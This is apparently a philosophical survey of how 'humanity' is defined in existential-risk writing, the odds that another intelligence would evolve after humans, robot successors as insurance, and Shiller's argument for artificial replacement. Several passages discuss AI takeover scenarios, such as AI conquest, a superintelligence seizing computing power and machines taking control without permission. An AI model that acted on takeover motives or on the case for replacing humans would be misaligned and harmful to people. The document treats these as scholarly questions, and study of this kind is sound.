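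Bostrom's and Ord's definitions can classify the same case differently, although Hilary Greaves (2023) treats them as essentially equivalent in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Suppose humans die out and raccoons later evolve into a technological species. The raccoons would be intelligent life from Earth, but we would not have given rise to them. (Bostrom wrote in 2009 that such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future.) Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants". It accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might not be bad, if unrelated moral agents made good use of the universe in our place. The definitions can also classify machines differently, because a machine could be extremely intelligent without responding to moral reasons.

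Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that destroys a large part of "the expected value of the future of humanity", where expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Greaves rejects the more obvious definition, the extinction of the human species, for three reasons. Our species must end eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Extinction also need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if beings as intelligent and sentient as we are replaced us. Finally, the definition is too narrow, because a permanent world dictatorship could be about as bad even if humans survived.

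Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happened, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The value of humanity's future is E − E(X), which leaves out good things that would happen without us, such as the pleasures of distant aliens. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

where α is a large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9. To find E(C), one asks what C would cause, and ignores what C would merely be evidence for. If a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the day people find out is only the day they learn of it.

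The formula still depends on the word "humanity", because X is humanity's extinction. Suppose E is 100, α is 0.5, and C is the replacement of humans by a contented AI civilisation worth 80. If "humanity" includes the AIs, X destroys them too, and E(X) is, say, 10. Humanity's future is then worth 90, and the replacement loses only 20 of that, well under half, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. If "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, the AIs survive X, so E(X) is also 80. Humanity's future is then worth only 20, and the replacement loses all of it, so it is an existential catastrophe. Greaves evidently intends the wide reading, but the formula doesn't specify it.

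*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) keeps its definition closer to ordinary people, equating existential risk with the "risk that humanity does not survive" over the next few thousand years. It uses "survive" loosely. Humanity fails to survive if human life ends completely, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity does survive if AI takes political control but leaves people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives. The definition ignores how happy people are, so humanity could count as surviving even if people were miserable.

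Some writers on AI deliberately focus on humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Bostrom's broader wording but sets it aside for the pragmatic reason that most of the literature and public debate is about humans. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential on the stated assumption that it would also end the prospects that matter. Both choices are reasonable as long as nobody expects humanity to have a successor.

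### Sauchelli's question

*Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), by the Hong Kong philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, starts from a standard argument for worrying about AI. A machine may become far better than any human at achieving its goals, but that ability doesn't guarantee that its goals are harmless. If they threatened us, we could hardly stop the machine, so it would be an existential risk to us.

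Sauchelli asks whom this last "us" covers. He assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings in this debate, since we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. Ord and Greaves both allow that we could outlast *Homo sapiens*. But if "us" can include members of another species, someone has to specify which ones and why, and Sauchelli finds that people rarely do. They also can't just assume that "us" excludes AI. If some AIs could count as "us", a future in which only they survived might not be our extinction.

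Sauchelli uses personal ontology, the branch of metaphysics concerned with what kind of thing each of us is, to determine who "we" are. He takes "us" to mean simply you, me and everyone else added together, whereas Finneron-Burns thinks of humanity as something separate from its members.

*Animalism* is the view that we are human organisms. On one version, you are essentially a living organism and cease to exist when your body stops functioning. On another, you can go on existing for a while as a corpse.

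On the *psychological approach*, we are minds or selves. Many people think that if a surgeon moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would wake up in the new body. If machines kept your old body breathing after all memory and experience had gone, the organism would still exist but the mind would not. Supporters disagree about which mental states matter (memory, consciousness, moral character, plans), how much of them must persist and how they must connect. On versions that stress memory, an event that cut everyone off from their memories could be an existential catastrophe even if every body survived.

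### What an AI would need in order to be one of us

An animalist would say that a silicon machine can't be one of us, however kind or clever it is, because it isn't an organism, and that we would be extinct if such machines replaced everyone.

Strict animalism also excludes our remote descendants if they belong to a different species. Sauchelli tries to fix this with a property he calls H. A being has H if it is *Homo sapiens* or any other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation might be ancestry together with traits such as language, tool use and complex social life. An animalist who holds that having H makes someone one of us can include evolved descendants. Sauchelli doubts that this works, because H covers an open-ended list of species, and such a list may not be able to determine our nature.

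H-animalism also has an awkward implication in another of Sauchelli's cases. The environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper part of their brains with artificial material. The original organisms would be gone, so the H-animalist must call this an extinction. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

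On the psychological approach, whether an AI could count as one of us depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness requires living tissue, an AI would have to be partly biological, and a descendant of the neurons that play Pong would be a better candidate than any language model. Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If they are right, a conscious superintelligence with the right kind of memories, plans and character could also qualify, perhaps as one of our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

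The psychological approach is also a problem for anyone who defines existential risk in terms of H. People who expect to survive as uploads believe we can exist without being organisms, so they can't consistently say only organisms are at risk. Sauchelli suspects Bostrom is in this position.

Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, can be part of humanity, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that we might still owe them moral consideration, as we do many animals outside humanity.

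### Wide enough and narrow enough

People who extend "us" beyond *Homo sapiens* therefore need a definition that includes some of our descendants but excludes a dangerous AI, and none of the obvious criteria does both well.

If biological ancestry defines humanity, then humanity includes whatever we evolve into and excludes machines. This definition is too broad, because it would include the descendants in a scenario of Bostrom's, cited by Finneron-Burns, in which humans evolve to be extremely numerous and unintelligent. It would also exclude an upload of your sister. Counting anything made by humans as a descendant would include the upload, but it would also include an AI that deleted her.

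Defining humanity by shared culture fits a case that Sauchelli describes, in which environmental damage turns our successors into a new species that still appreciates our culture, speaks some of our languages and improves on our technology. It seems natural to count them as us. But the same criterion could include a language model, even a hostile one, trained on more of our books than any descendant will read. It can also exclude people who are obviously human. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines generations that follow one another with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. He thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost, but it would be strange to say that these people were not human.

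Someone also has to decide which parts of our culture count. Lavazza and a co-author (2024) consider humanoid robots that would learn to imitate our salient characteristics and so hand down our value. They acknowledge that choosing these characteristics would be hard and suggest that an algorithm might do it, which comes close to letting machines decide who we are.

Psychological continuity works best for uploads, since a good upload remembers being the original person. It excludes any AI built from scratch, but it also excludes babies, because no child carries on its parents' memories or intentions. On a strict reading, "we" are therefore the people now alive, and we will be extinct in little more than a century. Loosening the test to "the same kind of mind" would include babies, but also any conscious alien or AI, even one that wants us dead, if its mind is enough like ours.

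Defining "humanity" by shared values would include a kind AI and exclude one that cares only about paperclips. But human values change. A medieval peasant would have found many of ours appalling, and our descendants in ten thousand years may disagree with us about nearly everything. Many people alive today also have terrible values and are still human.

Ord's appeal to moral agency works better because a being can respond to moral reasons without yet agreeing with us. He also requires that we gave rise to the agents. Together these conditions include descendants, uploads and decent AIs, and exclude aliens, raccoons and the paperclip maximizer. But they also include an AI that understands moral arguments and kills us anyway, as human murderers do.

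It may not matter much whether "humanity" includes a dangerous AI. A genocide is no less terrible because the killers are human, so we can condemn what the AI does without excluding it from humanity. Excluding it matters much only if nothing counts as an existential catastrophe while any member of humanity survives. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting near-extinction and lost autonomy, and Greaves avoids it by counting lost value.

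### Five end states

It is easier to compare the definitions on particular cases.

- **Slow evolution:** over a million years our descendants become a new species, about as clever, decent and happy as we are.
- **Universal uploading:** everyone freely chooses to upload, the bodies die, and the uploads are conscious and live well.
- **Peaceful succession:** humans die out by choice, and conscious AIs that respond to moral reasons flourish after them.
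- **Conscious conquest:** an AI that moral argument cannot move kills everyone and fills the galaxy with contented copies of itself.
- **Unconscious conquest:** an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and makes paperclips for ever.

All five are terminal but not final extinctions in Torres's sense, so those terms don't distinguish between them. The table shows which definitions count each as an existential catastrophe, assuming that Bostrom's "life" includes machines.

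| End state | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow evolution | No | No | No | Beyond their time frame |
| Universal uploading | No | No | No | Only if uploads are not human life |
| Peaceful succession | No | No | No, if the AIs' lives contain enough value | Yes |
| Conscious conquest | Depends on whether this future is "desirable" | Yes | No, if the copies' happiness makes up for most of the loss | Yes |
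| Unconscious conquest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Greaves's account, a conscious AI could murder eight billion people without causing an existential catastrophe, if enough happy copies of it came afterwards. The murders would still be monstrous, but the future as a whole might lose little value. Greaves also allows that a non-sentient AI could replace us without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Replacement by the paperclip AI would be a catastrophe because it makes only paperclips.

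Finneron-Burns thinks humanity requires human bodies, so she would say that it had ended in the uploading case and in all three AI cases. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams: whether humans or robots write the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may matter to us. Sauchelli objects that she needs a strong reason why kinship with other humans should matter to us before it can properly guide a choice between policies.

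### Which disagreements are about the word

One can test whether a dispute is verbal by describing the outcome without the word "humanity" and checking whether the two sides still disagree. In the case of slow evolution, little disagreement seems to remain. Much of the dispute about uploading also disappears, although people may still disagree about whether uploads are conscious and whether your upload would be you.

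Some claims about reducing risk are verbal in the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, "preserving something of humanity" even if humanity on Earth ends. This will be little comfort to a listener who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive. But the speaker and listener may agree on every fact about the capsule, including that it carries no people, and differ only over what "humanity" means.

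Estimates of risk can differ for this reason too. Suppose two forecasters agree completely about what is likely to happen, and both give a 10% chance to unconscious conquest and a 20% chance to peaceful succession within the next few thousand years. A forecaster who counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes, as Cappelen and colleagues do, will report a 30% risk, while one who counts only the conquest, as Ord does, will report 10%.

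Their disagreement about peaceful succession may be about value as well as the meaning of "humanity". Ord and Finneron-Burns could agree that no human remains and that conscious AIs are flourishing, and still disagree about whether that is any better than an empty world. Defining "humanity" can settle whether it still exists, but not how much that matters. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes a related dispute over whether our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives or also from a value in humanity's existence itself.

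Defining "humanity" also leaves open whether Being Extinct is bad at all. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) considers extinction by AI, where equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views conflict even when everyone uses "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens*. A definition also doesn't answer the political objection that "humanity" hides differences among humans. People who agree on every fact about conscious conquest may still disagree about whether any number of contented machines could make up for the killing.

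## The odds that another intelligence would follow humans

Whether a successor species, such as technological raccoons, would count as "humanity" matters little if none will ever evolve. Futures researchers who include a successor species in their calculations treat it as a second chance for intelligent life. If humans fail, another species might develop technology, avoid destroying itself and spread beyond the Earth. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is and on what that species would do if it succeeded.

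### Tonn's comparison

The political scientist Bruce Tonn asked what gives life on Earth the best chance of outlasting the planet. In *Distant futures and the environment* (2002), he assumed that another sufficiently intelligent species would probably not evolve if humans died out. His argument in *Futures sustainability* (2007) could work even if such a species might evolve.

The Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, so life has to settle somewhere outside the solar system first, and Tonn thinks it needs an intelligent species to do so. Some people are so disgusted by the damage humans do that they think other life would be better off without us. Tonn tests this idea with three probabilities:

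- **p** is the chance that humans avoid extinction and settle elsewhere in time.
- **q** is the chance that a new intelligent species evolves if humans die out.
- **r** is the chance that this species, once it exists, avoids extinction and settles elsewhere in time.

If humans carry on, life's chance of escape is p. If humans die out, a new species has to evolve and then succeed, so the chance is q × r. Human extinction is therefore the better bet for life on Earth only if

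q × r > p

If p is the chance that humans succeed, q the chance that another intelligent species evolves after our extinction, and r the chance that this species then succeeds, extinction offers better odds only when r is greater than p/q. Since r can't be more than 1, this is impossible when q is smaller than p. It is also impossible if the new species would be exactly as likely to succeed as humans, because q would then have to be greater than 1. If q is one in four, the new species must be more than four times as likely to succeed as we are. Tonn finds this hard to justify, because a new species could as easily be worse than us as better.

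Tonn's comparison understates the case for humans. If we carry on and fail, another species might evolve later, so life's chance with humans is p plus (1 − p) times the chance that a later species succeeds. Suppose p is 5%, q is 50% and r is 20%. Under his inequality, extinction gives life the better chance, 10% (q × r) against 5%. But if our later failure left the planet in as good a state as it is in now, carrying on would give life a chance of 5% + 95% × 10%, or 14.5%. Extinction now would give life a better chance only if our later failure cut the next species' chance from 10% to below about 5.3%. Humans might do that much damage, for example by killing off most large animals, but anyone who favours extinction on these grounds has to argue that we would.

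Tonn counts only whether life escapes, and a galaxy full of cruel, miserable creatures would count as a success. To correct for this, let v be the value of the newcomers' future divided by the value of ours. Human extinction is then the better bet only if v × q × r > p. (This ignores the further chance that a species evolves after a later human failure.)

| p | q | r | v | v × q × r | Better bet |
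|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 1 | 6% | Humans |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 6 | 36% | Extinction |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 1 | 10% | Extinction |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 4% | Humans |

The value factor, v, can reverse the answer in either direction, and it is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. It could even be negative, if the newcomers spread suffering. If they would be about as good at surviving as we are, v must exceed 1/q, where q is the probability of re-evolution, for their expected future to be worth more than ours. Even someone who thinks re-evolution is as likely as not would then have to expect the newcomers' future to be more than twice as good as ours, and nothing we know about evolution supports that.

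Tonn's "*Homo sapiens*" includes any species that evolves from us or that we engineer, so his argument gives no reason to prefer present-day humans to posthumans. The argument also works differently for AI, because if people build a capable AI before they die out, q is close to 1 and the case for replacement depends almost entirely on r and v.

### A pathogen and an asteroid

Re-evolution matters more for comparing one catastrophe with another. A pathogen that kills every human but few other animals would cause a terminal extinction, and so would an asteroid that kills every human and every other large land animal. But the pathogen would leave monkeys, elephants and crows, while the asteroid would leave little on land bigger than a dog.

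Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a pathogen this century is 1% and the chance of such an asteroid is 0.05%. Someone who cares only about human survival should worry 20 times as much about the pathogen. Suppose also that intelligence would have an 80% chance of re-evolving after the pathogen and a 20% chance after the asteroid. The chance of losing intelligent life for good is then 1% × 20% = 0.2% from the pathogen and 0.05% × 80% = 0.04% from the asteroid, so the pathogen is only five times as worrying. If re-evolution is unlikely in both cases, say 10% after the pathogen and 2% after the asteroid, the pathogen is still about 18 times as worrying, and we could almost ignore the difference in the odds of re-evolution.

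Nuclear winter and extreme climate change would resemble the asteroid if they killed many other species. A hostile AI could be worse than either, because it would still be around to stop any new species from taking over. So giving weight to re-evolution tends to make engineered diseases look relatively less bad and hostile AI worse, though a pathogen that killed eight billion people would be just as terrible for them.

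The pathogen may also harm our likeliest successors. Bussiere (2016), in *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?*, points out that a new disease capable of killing all of us would be most dangerous to the other great apes, whose remaining populations are already fragile. Chimpanzees might well die out before we do. The asteroid may leave more hope than it seems to. The last one to cause a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago, and small shrew-like mammals that survived it were our ancestors. If the Earth has a billion years left, that is enough time for 15 such intervals, though nobody knows whether any of them would produce another intelligent species.

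### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably very rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, and the Sun's normal lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star, so it would be odd if intelligence normally took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it normally took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer, so on most planets time runs out before intelligence evolves. Observers exist only on the few planets where it evolves in time, and they will usually find that they arrived late.

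Carter explained the delay by a few "hard steps" that evolution has to take on the way to intelligence. In his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a step is hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose n such steps must happen in order, and each has a tiny but constant chance of happening each year. The chance of completing them all by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets that complete them within their habitable lifetime L, the steps fall like n points scattered at random along a line of length L. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time left after intelligence appears. So the expected time left is L/(n + 1). In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), Hanson also concluded that the gaps between the steps should be about as long as the time remaining.

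The formula also gives an estimate of n from the time left. Carter thought that life on Earth had about five billion years to go, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models give a much shorter time, because the brightening Sun will overheat the planet and starve plants of carbon dioxide long before it burns out. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) assumes that complex life has another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. If life could have started 4.2 billion years ago and one billion years remain, L is 5.2 billion years and n is about four. Andrew Watson found that four steps fit best, Carter later preferred five or six, and David Waltham found that as many as 12 are statistically compatible with the record.

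Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the steps (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, in various combinations) and asked how long each would normally take. They assumed almost nothing about these times at the start, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years. In the versions with three or four steps, after they accounted for the fossil dates, over 99% of the probability fell on rates at which a planet like Earth would have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time.

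That number depends heavily on the upper limit. We can't tell from the fossil record whether a step normally takes a trillion years or a billion times longer, because in either case observers exist only on planets where it happened unusually early. A higher limit therefore makes intelligence look rarer, but only a very low one would make it look common. With three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to rule out anything slower than about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that Earth's chance of producing intelligence exceeded one in ten. The result also depends on whether our own existence is evidence that observers are common, which is disputed. If it is, the very slow rates can be discounted.

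These are the odds of getting from a lifeless planet to people. After a disease that killed only humans, complex cells, sex, animals and large brains would all still exist, so only the last step would have to happen again. If that step takes 100 million years on average, another intelligent species is almost certain to appear in the next billion. If it takes a billion years, the chance is about 63%; if ten billion, about 10%; and if a hundred billion, about 1%. Tonn asked whether intelligence could re-evolve "from bacteria" in time, and answered very possibly not. His pessimism is reasonable if only bacteria survive, but much less relevant to a catastrophe that baboons survive.

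### The case against hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of why humans arrived late. Humans could not have lived on the early Earth, although Carter had treated its surface as habitable for them from the start. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere seems to have reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. If humans could not exist until the air changed, we can explain their late arrival without assuming that their evolution required improbable steps.

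The main evidence that the steps were improbable is that each appears to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give several other possible explanations for this. An innovation could have happened many times and left only one surviving line. For example, a single-celled organism called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures some 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. We know of only three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first species to make a breakthrough may also leave no room for others. Humans may have done this by driving rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction, though this is disputed.

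If humans have been holding other species back, our disappearance would make a new intelligence more likely. The journalist Alan Weisman has suggested that baboons' potential may have gone undeveloped because we were "first out of the trees". Bell's *Who Might Replace Us?* also quotes his guess that finding ready-made human tools could speed up the finders' intellectual development. But the rivals most likely to have taken our place were other humans, such as the Neanderthals, who are already extinct.

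Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen was plentiful, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. This made fast rates more likely, but over 60% of the probability still went to rates at which intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Much of this again comes from the upper limit. So the oxygen explanation removes a reason for thinking that intelligence is hard to evolve, but doesn't show that it is easy. Mills and colleagues propose testing the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have refuted, by looking for oxygen and signs of technology on other planets. Both should be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps.

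Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, place the difficulty in just two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in both cases the interpreter depends on the code. The molecules that read the genetic code, for example, are built from instructions written in it. Evolution can't easily improve one part at a time, because the code, its interpreter and the feedback that keeps them working together must all fit one another. They offer this argument as a conjecture supported by a mathematical model, and they don't calculate how long language should take to evolve. If they are right, life after humans would keep the genetic code but would have to develop language again. Crows' ability to open puzzle boxes would then be rather weak evidence that another intelligence will soon succeed us.

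In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that we shouldn't rely on another technological species evolving after us. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which may be long enough. But we see no other civilisations in the sky, and one explanation is that some step on the way to a technological species is extremely unlikely. This is modest evidence, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky in a few ways, and Mills and colleagues note that most searchers aren't surprised to have found nothing. It also doesn't show which step is unlikely. If that step is the origin of life, re-evolution on Earth could still be easy, because life has already begun here.

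A reasonable estimate of q for the human-only pathogen could therefore be almost anywhere from 1% to well over 50%. It should be lower for the asteroid, and far lower for anything that leaves only microbes. Tonn's conclusion doesn't require much more precise estimates than these, but comparing the pathogen with the asteroid does.

### Octopuses and ants

Tim Coulson, a biologist at Oxford and the author of *The Universal History of Us*, thinks octopuses could take our place if humans and the other great apes died out, though he does not predict that they will. Octopuses solve problems, handle objects skilfully and signal to one another with flashes of colour, and some have climbed out of their laboratory tanks at night to visit neighbouring ones. Coulson is more doubtful about the surviving primates, because they depend on close social groups that a collapsing environment might break up.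 He concedes that octopuses are unlikely to do well on land because they have no skeleton, but speculates that they might build cities under the sea and eventually make breathing equipment for hunting ashore.

The octopus supports the view that intelligence evolves readily. Its last common ancestor with us was probably a small, unintelligent marine worm, so its line and ours became intelligent separately. But civilisation takes much more than intelligent individuals. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't pass on what she has learned. Octopuses also can't light fires underwater, and it is hard to see how they would smelt metal without fire.

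Bussiere objects more generally that evolution favours intelligence only where it helps animals to survive and reproduce. Large brains use a lot of energy, and most animals do well with small ones. Of the animals that have arguably dominated the Earth, only humans have had our combination of intelligence and manual dexterity. The dinosaurs had well over 100 million years and, as far as anyone can tell, never built anything. Bussiere thinks it more sensible to expect successors that are neither especially intelligent nor especially social, and mentions the popular suggestion that ants will take over. Ants could dominate the planet in the biological sense without making any of the decisions that people now make.

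Coulson needs only enough chances for intelligence to evolve somewhere, even if evolution doesn't aim at it. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be very improbable because only one species out of perhaps 50 billion had evolved it. Carl Sagan answered that many unlikely routes can add up to a likely result. If 20 separate groups of animals each had a 5% chance of producing a technological species over the next billion years, and their chances were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 64%. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 5% or 0.0005%, and the chances may not be independent, because a single obstacle such as language could hold back both octopuses and baboons.

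### Artificial successors as insurance

People could also prepare a successor themselves. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) would build humanoid robots as successors only if humanity were dying, because they regard extinction as a great loss. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot companion to impersonate her seriously ill daughter if the girl dies. Each of their robots would learn one person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections, and store many of that person's memories as stories, sounds and images. As the population shrank, robots would help the last survivors arrange robot copies of themselves.

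This would take a long time, so the plan is mainly for slow disasters, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable epidemics. In a sudden nuclear war, only robots already built would be useful, and there would be few of them. Even in a slow disaster, nobody could build billions of robots, so someone would have to decide who got a copy.

The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of what is valuable about humanity, because they could treat one another well and keep using our knowledge. If the disaster had killed everything, they might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards beings like us. The robots would then be more a way of raising q than a replacement for us.

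Alexandre Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, accepts that some insurance against extinction may be wise but doubts that robot successors would provide it when we most needed it. One of the main threats to humanity is a hostile superintelligence. Following Bostrom, Erler expects such a system to seek more and more computing power whatever its final goal. The robots would need computing power too, so the superintelligence would have a motive to stop anyone from building them, or to take them apart.

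Lavazza and Vilaça anticipated part of this objection. They suggest that a large enough network of successors might defeat the rogue AI, and that an AI could conceivably destroy humanity without taking over all the world's computers. Erler replies that if friendly machines could defeat the rogue AI, they should also be able to save the humans, in which case we wouldn't need successors. And if the successors survive only because the AI happens to leave them alone, the plan provides little insurance. This seems right, so while the plan might help against a slow climate disaster, it offers very little against AI.

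Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI could be a "super-successor", since humans made it and it would contain much of what we had done. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother and had both good and bad descendants. Erler finds such a successor unlikely in the usual scenarios, where an unconscious system pursues a badly specified goal. His example, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is an AI that gives everyone cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. Such a system seems unlikely to inherit anything from us worth keeping.

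Even if robots outlived us, their survival might be worthless. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we wrote a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. If hardly anyone would, then in Tonn's terms v is close to zero for unconscious robots, however well they survive. They would be worth having mainly if they could bring back creatures that feel. Conscious robots would be much better successors, but nobody knows how to build one or how to tell whether a robot is conscious. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply to Erler that the robots would still be worth creating, though not to hasten our extinction.

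Unlike an ordinary insurance policy, the plan also creates a risk, because machines that could run the world after humans are gone could also take control without our permission while we are still alive. Anyone who builds them in large numbers has to be confident that they won't do this.

### Catalogues of possible futures

Some futures researchers list possible outcomes without estimating their odds. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve, sorted mainly by what happens to humans and superintelligent AI. In two of them AI replaces us. The "conquerors" get rid of us because they consider us a threat or a nuisance, while the "descendants" give us a graceful exit, and we regard them much as proud parents regard a child who has outdone them. In several others humans live alongside AI or under its rule, including one in which an all-powerful AI keeps some of us like zoo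 animals. In another, humanity destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence.

In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) use four much broader types. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays much as it is, though they think this is unlikely to last into the distant future. In a catastrophe trajectory, some event greatly harms it. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical technology changes it fundamentally, and in an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth.

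None of the four types is reserved for successors. Tegmark's descendants would presumably belong under technological transformation, and also under the astronomical type if they settled the galaxy. His conquerors look more like a catastrophe, though they too might settle the galaxy. These classifications assume that a civilisation of machines can still be a *human* civilisation. An octopus civilisation 50 million years from now has no obvious place in either list.

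The catalogues are useful for finding gaps in an argument. Tegmark's list, for example, includes several outcomes in which humans neither merge with AI nor die out, which the claim that they must do one or the other leaves out. Baum and colleagues' types are a reminder that doing nothing probably won't keep things as they are.

The share of outcomes on a list that involve replacement doesn't show how likely replacement is. AI replaces humans in two of Tegmark's twelve outcomes, but that doesn't make the chance of replacement one in six. If he had split the conqueror outcome into one where AI uses viruses and one where it uses drones, AI would replace humans in three of thirteen outcomes, but the danger would be the same. Vivid detail can also make an outcome seem more probable, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

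The labels can also imply a value judgement. The "descendants" and "conquerors" scenarios both end with machines and no people. They differ in how humans disappear and how they feel about it, but a sufficiently clever conqueror could make its victims feel a parent's pride in it.

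## The argument that better lives justify replacement

If people could build successors whose lives went far better than ours, perhaps we ought to make way for them. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* notes that Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested something like this decades ago. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller turned the suggestion into an argument with explicit premises, which makes it easier to see where one might disagree.

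### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love, and write novels about their own self-doubt. He admits he can't properly defend this assumption, but sketches a reason to believe it. Engineers keep getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If neurons control all our behaviour, enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement would make a creature that behaves as we do, and it would be hard to insist that it felt nothing.

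Shiller also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices. Evolution shaped our ancestors to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have, and treat outsiders cruelly. In a later online comment, Shiller explained that making a natural creature happy means working with the body and mind evolution gave it, whereas we could probably design an artificial creature to our specifications. This assumption looks doubtful now that engineers train AI systems instead of specifying their traits one by one.

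Shiller next needs a principle about future generations, and he starts with one that most people already accept. Under the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, we shouldn't improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who those future people are. The last clause matters because big policies change who is born. If we burn coal for another fifty years, people will meet different partners and have different children than if we stopped. Those who live in the hotter world of 2200 would never have existed without the coal, so if their lives are worth living, it hasn't made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and hardly anyone thinks it excuses burning the coal.

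Under the positive counterpart, the *Future Beneficence Principle*, we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, again even if different beings come to exist as a result. Shiller argues that people who accept nonmaleficence have no good reason to reject beneficence.

Shiller then argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that artificial lives could come much closer. Land, energy and effort are limited, so whatever we use to support a human population we can't use to support an artificial one. He concludes that once we can design creatures that live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should let the human race die out and devote the resources to them. He calls this the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all other animals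 too, because life in the wild involves so much suffering.

### The comparison with choosing a child

Shiller supports his argument with a parallel from reproductive ethics. Savulescu's principle of *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends this to the choice between a biological child and an artificial one. He thinks that if the artificial child would have the better life, it is morally irrelevant that it is made of silicon.

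The parallel is weaker than it looks. *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) states the principle for couples who have decided to have a child, and *Procreative beneficence and in vitro gametogenesis* (Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu, 2012) applies it to couples who plan to have one. The principle can help a couple choose between embryos, but it doesn't give them a reason to have a child, let alone imply that a whole species should stop having children.

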